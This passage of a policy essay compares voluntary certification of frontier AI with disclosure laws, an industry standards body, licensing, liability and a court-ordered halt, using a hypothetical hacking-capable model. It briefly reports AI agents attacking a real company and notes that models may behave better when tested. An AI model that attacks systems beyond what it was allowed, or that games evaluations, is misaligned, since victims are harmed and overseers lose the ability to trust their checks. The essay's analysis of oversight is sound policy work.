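Supporters see pledges as practice for later rules. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Auditors working under the accord could learn what access they need and how long the work takes before a legislature sets the details.

Some US states now require safety frameworks that AI companies first adopted voluntarily. Anthropic published the first framework for managing the risks of frontier models in 2023, and 16 companies promised to write similar documents at the Seoul summit in 2024. California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. CSIS found that lawmakers tend to require what companies already do, so stronger voluntary practices can raise the eventual legal minimum. Lawmakers also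 tend to copy the weaknesses of those practices. For example, companies set their own danger thresholds in the voluntary frameworks, and they still do under the Illinois law.

Critics think a pledge can make a law seem unnecessary. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the accord as having achieved its goal, since the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

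The companies had reason to calm the public. In a poll shortly before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same article reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Neither fact proves that the companies signed to prevent a law, and they have other ways to influence one, such as political donations.

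A pledge made to avoid regulation can still do some good. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued that polluters facing a credible threat of regulation will clean up voluntarily, just enough to convince campaigners that lobbying for a law is not worth the effort. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups. On this account, the accord will achieve the most while Congress looks ready to act. If that threat fades, companies will have less reason to hire demanding auditors.

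The two views predict different company responses to proposals for compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which is some evidence that their promises were not just a way to avoid such a law. A federal bill requiring all six companies to hire qualified auditors and let them finish and publish their findings would be a harder test.

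## Certification compared with other approaches

Outside assessment is one way to make AI safer. Developers can also do the safety work themselves, and governments can require disclosure, license models before release, make developers pay for harm, or stop frontier development. Certification and these five alternatives differ mainly in how soon somebody outside the company learns of a danger and whether that person can act on it.

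### A model that can hack

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. On 10 March its safety team finds that the model can break into an ordinary corporate network without help. The company adds safeguards against hacking requests and plans to release the model on 1 May. The company has not noticed that a determined user can bypass the safeguards in about an hour.

If the model goes on sale as it is, there is a 50% chance that criminals will use it in an attack that costs other businesses $400 million, so the expected damage is $200 million. A fix would take two months and cost the company $60 million in lost sales. The fix is well worth making, but most of the benefit would go to other businesses.

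The example is realistic, since OpenAI's models have already broken into a simulated company network and attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

### Internal safety work

A developer's own staff test its models, build the safeguards and advise on whether to release. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, holds that outside assessment can complement this work but not replace it. It points out that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous, secure assessments. The Forum is right that assessors cannot take over this work, because somebody has to watch every training run, including those when no assessor is there.

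Duball reports that President Trump, a defender of self-regulation, told reporters it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute regards the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but adds that it leaves questions open.

The safety team in the example knows about the hacking ability on 10 March, earlier than any outsider could. But it has missed the weakness in its own safeguards, and only the company's executives, who may be in a hurry, can delay the release. Duball reports that OpenAI's executives called for faster testing before the Hugging Face attack, and that the testing then lacked appropriate security checks.

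### Mandatory disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois has added that requirement to a similar set of duties. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the later bills focused on transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, and dropped provisions such as liability for developers.

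John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this choice in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues make a related argument in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how to carry out SB 53. They argue that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and that disclosure gives them evidence for better rules later.

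Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust, because many important details are rightly confidential, the rest need expert interpretation, and outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. The two positions are partly compatible. Bailey describes disclosure as a start, and Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The harder disagreement is over whether audits should wait until disclosure has shown what auditors should check.

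On the other side, R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to produce. A full description of the safeguards in the example would certainly help the criminals. Developers may redact such details, but then readers cannot check them.

The public would learn about the hacking ability by 1 May, the company's deadline for publishing its report on the model. California's emergency services office might learn of it slightly earlier or later, because it normally receives summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. In the published report, the company would honestly state that it had tested its safeguards and found them adequate. Researchers who read it would know what to attack, and might find the weakness before criminals did.

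No state official could stop the release. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but this company has made an honest mistake. SB 53 also might not cover the attack. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and this attack would cause $400 million in damage.

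### Certification

An independent assessor who starts in late March, with access to the model and its safeguards, might find the weakness by mid-April. Outside testers are good at breaking safeguards, so suppose the chance of finding it is 80%.

The finding reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. If the certificate is voluntary and the company delays release after only half of bad findings, the assessment leads to a fix 40% of the time and cuts the expected damage from $200 million to $120 million. If the company cannot sell the model without the certificate, the same assessment cuts the expected damage to $40 million.

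Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American body to test frontier models. His model is FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and disciplines them under the supervision of a federal agency. In Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the plan has these main features:

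- Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.
- A model would count as frontier-class if it scored highly enough on the body's benchmarks, whatever its country of origin.
- Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.
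- The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret ones.
- If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Competing certifiers have to win customers, and a developer can look for a lenient one. A single body would leave developers no choice of certifier. It would also evaluate every frontier model, so it could compare them on the same tests.

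If a single body certifies every model, its mistakes affect all of them, and developers who fund it jointly can press it to go easy on them all. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) reports several criticisms of the Google DeepMind CEO's proposal for an AI standards body. A Gartner analyst argues that companies must put shareholders first, so only external regulation can protect the public. An analyst at Greyhound Research expects other countries to distrust US-led tests, which might favour intelligence and industrial policy over privacy and reliability.

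One executive quoted by 葉 supports the plan but prefers a different precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies set it up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to review one another's plants. The example is encouraging because the companies policed themselves, knowing that one accident could ruin them all. But nuclear plants also had a government regulator with the power to close them, and American AI developers have no such regulator.

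By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them or to learn the other company's secrets.

The body could begin reviewing the hacking model on 1 April. While the scheme was voluntary, a bad result would have no more force than one from a private assessor. Once it became compulsory, failing would keep the model off the American market, and the scheme would amount to a licensing system run by an industry-funded body.

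### Government licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until a public agency has approved it. A stricter version would also require permission to train the model or use it internally. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban the release of advanced systems whose developers had not taken part in a federal evaluation programme.

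Licensing requires an agency that understands the technology. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) urge Congress to create a new expert agency because, they argue, the government has relied for too long on laws written for other purposes and industries. They are calling for a capable regulator in general, which could also enforce disclosure or audits without issuing licences.

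The agency would have the clearest power to stop the hacking model on 1 May. It would also have the hardest decision, because it would have to set how strong a safeguard must be when experts have not agreed on a pass mark. Victims would bear the loss from a wrong approval unless they could recover it from the developer, while the developer and its customers would bear the loss if the agency refused a sound model. Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed, so they may be too cautious.

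A licence required only for release would miss some dangers that arise earlier. The company in the example has been able to use its model internally since March. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test at OpenAI, so a rule about release might not have prevented it.

Another option is to let the government intervene later. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but officials cannot recall one that people around the world have already downloaded.

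### Liability after harm

Liability makes a developer compensate the people it harms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, is one of the main defenders of liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even when no regulator knows what precautions to demand.

In the example, the fix costs $60 million and the expected damage is $200 million, so a company that knew about the weakness would fix it if it expected to pay more than 30% of the damage. It might expect to pay less, because victims would have to show which model the criminals used and persuade a court that the developer shared the blame, and some would never sue.

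A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they are still solvent.

The class action over the Hugging Face attack may show how courts will treat such claims. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

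Lawsuits are slow. In the example, outsiders would learn only after the attack that the safeguards were weak, and a court might take years to decide who should pay. But a court can order a company to hand over internal emails and test results, which may reveal more than a voluntary audit would have.

### A halt to frontier development

Public Citizen and three other American non-profits want a court to stop the most advanced AI work. On 12 November 2026 they filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

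Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems; developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape control. Their complaint relies heavily on the executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. These warnings are good evidence that the companies know of a serious risk, but weaker evidence that a particular practice breaks the law. No court had ruled on the case when Bot Mutiny described it.

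Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida's attorney general wants a narrower measure, a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida filed the motion, and said it would not resume until further safeguards were in place. If the motion prompted the pause, the threat of a court order has changed a frontier developer's plans more than any certificate has.

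Sceptics ask what a halt would prohibit. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a company would break a ban on recursive self-improvement by letting a coding agent improve its training software. Lorica considers it more practical to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but somebody must set the criteria and decide whether a model meets them.

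A halt that binds only American companies may also gain little time, because the leading Chinese models are only months behind in hacking ability. Supporters can answer that some Chinese developers learn from the leading American companies and might slow down if those companies stopped. A lasting halt would still need agreement with China.

Companies that slow down together without an official order take a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit that accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies might be able to coordinate a slowdown with less legal risk through a federally supervised body, such as the one Hassabis proposes.

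A halt that began before March 2027 would have prevented the hacking model from existing, so nobody would have needed to find its weakness. It would also have kept the model from everyone who would have used it well, including security teams that could have searched their own networks for flaws.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Which outsiders learn that the safeguards are weak, and when | Who can stop the release | Who pays for a mistake |
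|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety work | None before the attack | The company's executives | The victims |
| Mandatory disclosure | Researchers, after 1 May, if they find the weakness themselves | The company's executives | The victims |
| Voluntary certification | The assessor, by mid-April, if the tests work | The company's executives | The victims, and the assessor if its reputation suffers |
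| Licence | Officials or their assessors, before release, if the tests work | The agency | The victims of a wrong approval; the developer and its customers after a wrong refusal |
| Liability | Victims and courts, after the attack | The company's executives, who may fear a lawsuit | The developer, up to what it owns and as far as victims can prove their case |
| Halt | None, because there is no model | A court or government | People who would have benefited from the model |

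With certification, an outsider learns about an AI system's safety problems early, but the company still decides whether to release it. Licensing gives that decision to someone who does not profit from the release. Liability leaves the decision with the company but changes how much a wrong one costs it.

### How the approaches depend on one another

A licensing agency would get most of the evidence it needs from the same tests that certifiers use. The agency could employ its own testers, as Britain does, or rely on approved private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest American developers. OpenAI has backed that bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

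In an ordinary negligence case, a judge or jury applies a standard of care by asking whether the developer took reasonable precautions. This is difficult when nobody has written down what reasonable precautions are. A certification standard can serve as a benchmark, and so can the frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish.

An assessor's report can also strengthen a lawsuit. Suppose the company in the example expects to pay 20% of any damage, or $40 million on average. It would not fix the model, because the fix costs more than that. A written warning from an assessor would help victims prove that the company knew of the risk, and might raise the share to 50%, or $100 million. The company would then fix the model. But a company that foresees this may prefer not to hire an assessor, which is a good reason to make the assessment compulsory.

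Disclosure and audits also work better together. A published framework gives auditors specific claims to check, and readers can use the auditors' findings to judge which claims to believe. Even a halt requires outside assessment. Florida's request depends on independent guardrails, so somebody would have to judge when OpenAI had installed them. An international halt would need inspectors able to detect a secret training run. Nobody could provide that level of assurance when Brundage and colleagues assessed the field in January 2026.

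### For which risks is certification more effective?

The case for certification is strongest for frequent, measurable faults that hurt the customer, such as leaked data, wrong refunds or an agent that obeys malicious instructions. Assessors can test for these faults, and buyers have a reason to ask for the results. Few customers could interpret the developer's own technical reports, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Licensing every office chatbot would take far more officials than any government has.

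For the hacking model, certification is better than disclosure at finding the weakness, but a licence is better at getting it fixed. Suppose certification and licensing use the same test, which also wrongly fails 10% of models with sound safeguards. Suppose too that a model that fails needs two more months of work, costing $60 million, and that under voluntary certification the company ignores half of all failures.

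| Expected cost per model | Voluntary certificate | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards: damage to others | $120 million | $40 million |
| Weak safeguards: cost of delay | $24 million | $48 million |
| Sound safeguards: cost of delay | $3 million | $6 million |

The licence saves $56 million for each weak model and wastes an extra $3 million on each sound one, so it is the better choice if more than about one model in 20 is weak. But if official review delayed every release by an extra month, at a cost of $30 million per release, the licence would be worthwhile only if more than half of all models were weak. An agency should therefore do its tests while the developer prepares the release.

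The size of the harm matters even more. If the expected damage from a weak model were $2 billion instead of $200 million, the licence would be worth even the extra month's delay as long as more than about one model in 24 was weak. So voluntary certification is easiest to justify where a failure would do limited damage, and the case for a compulsory check grows quickly as the potential damage rises.

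This calculation assumes a test that catches 80% of weak models. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, dangerous models may receive official approval. People who think assessors cannot yet detect the worst dangers therefore have a consistent argument for a halt. Those who trust the tests more will think a halt sacrifices a lot to avoid risks that licensing could control.

Product certificates and release licences do little about dangers that arise inside the company before release. Audits of the whole organisation, or assessors who work there, can address these better if they can report to somebody with the power to intervene. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are also hard to certify against, because an assessor may have only a few weeks with the model. Incident reports and lawsuits are more likely to reveal them, but only after some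 people have suffered.
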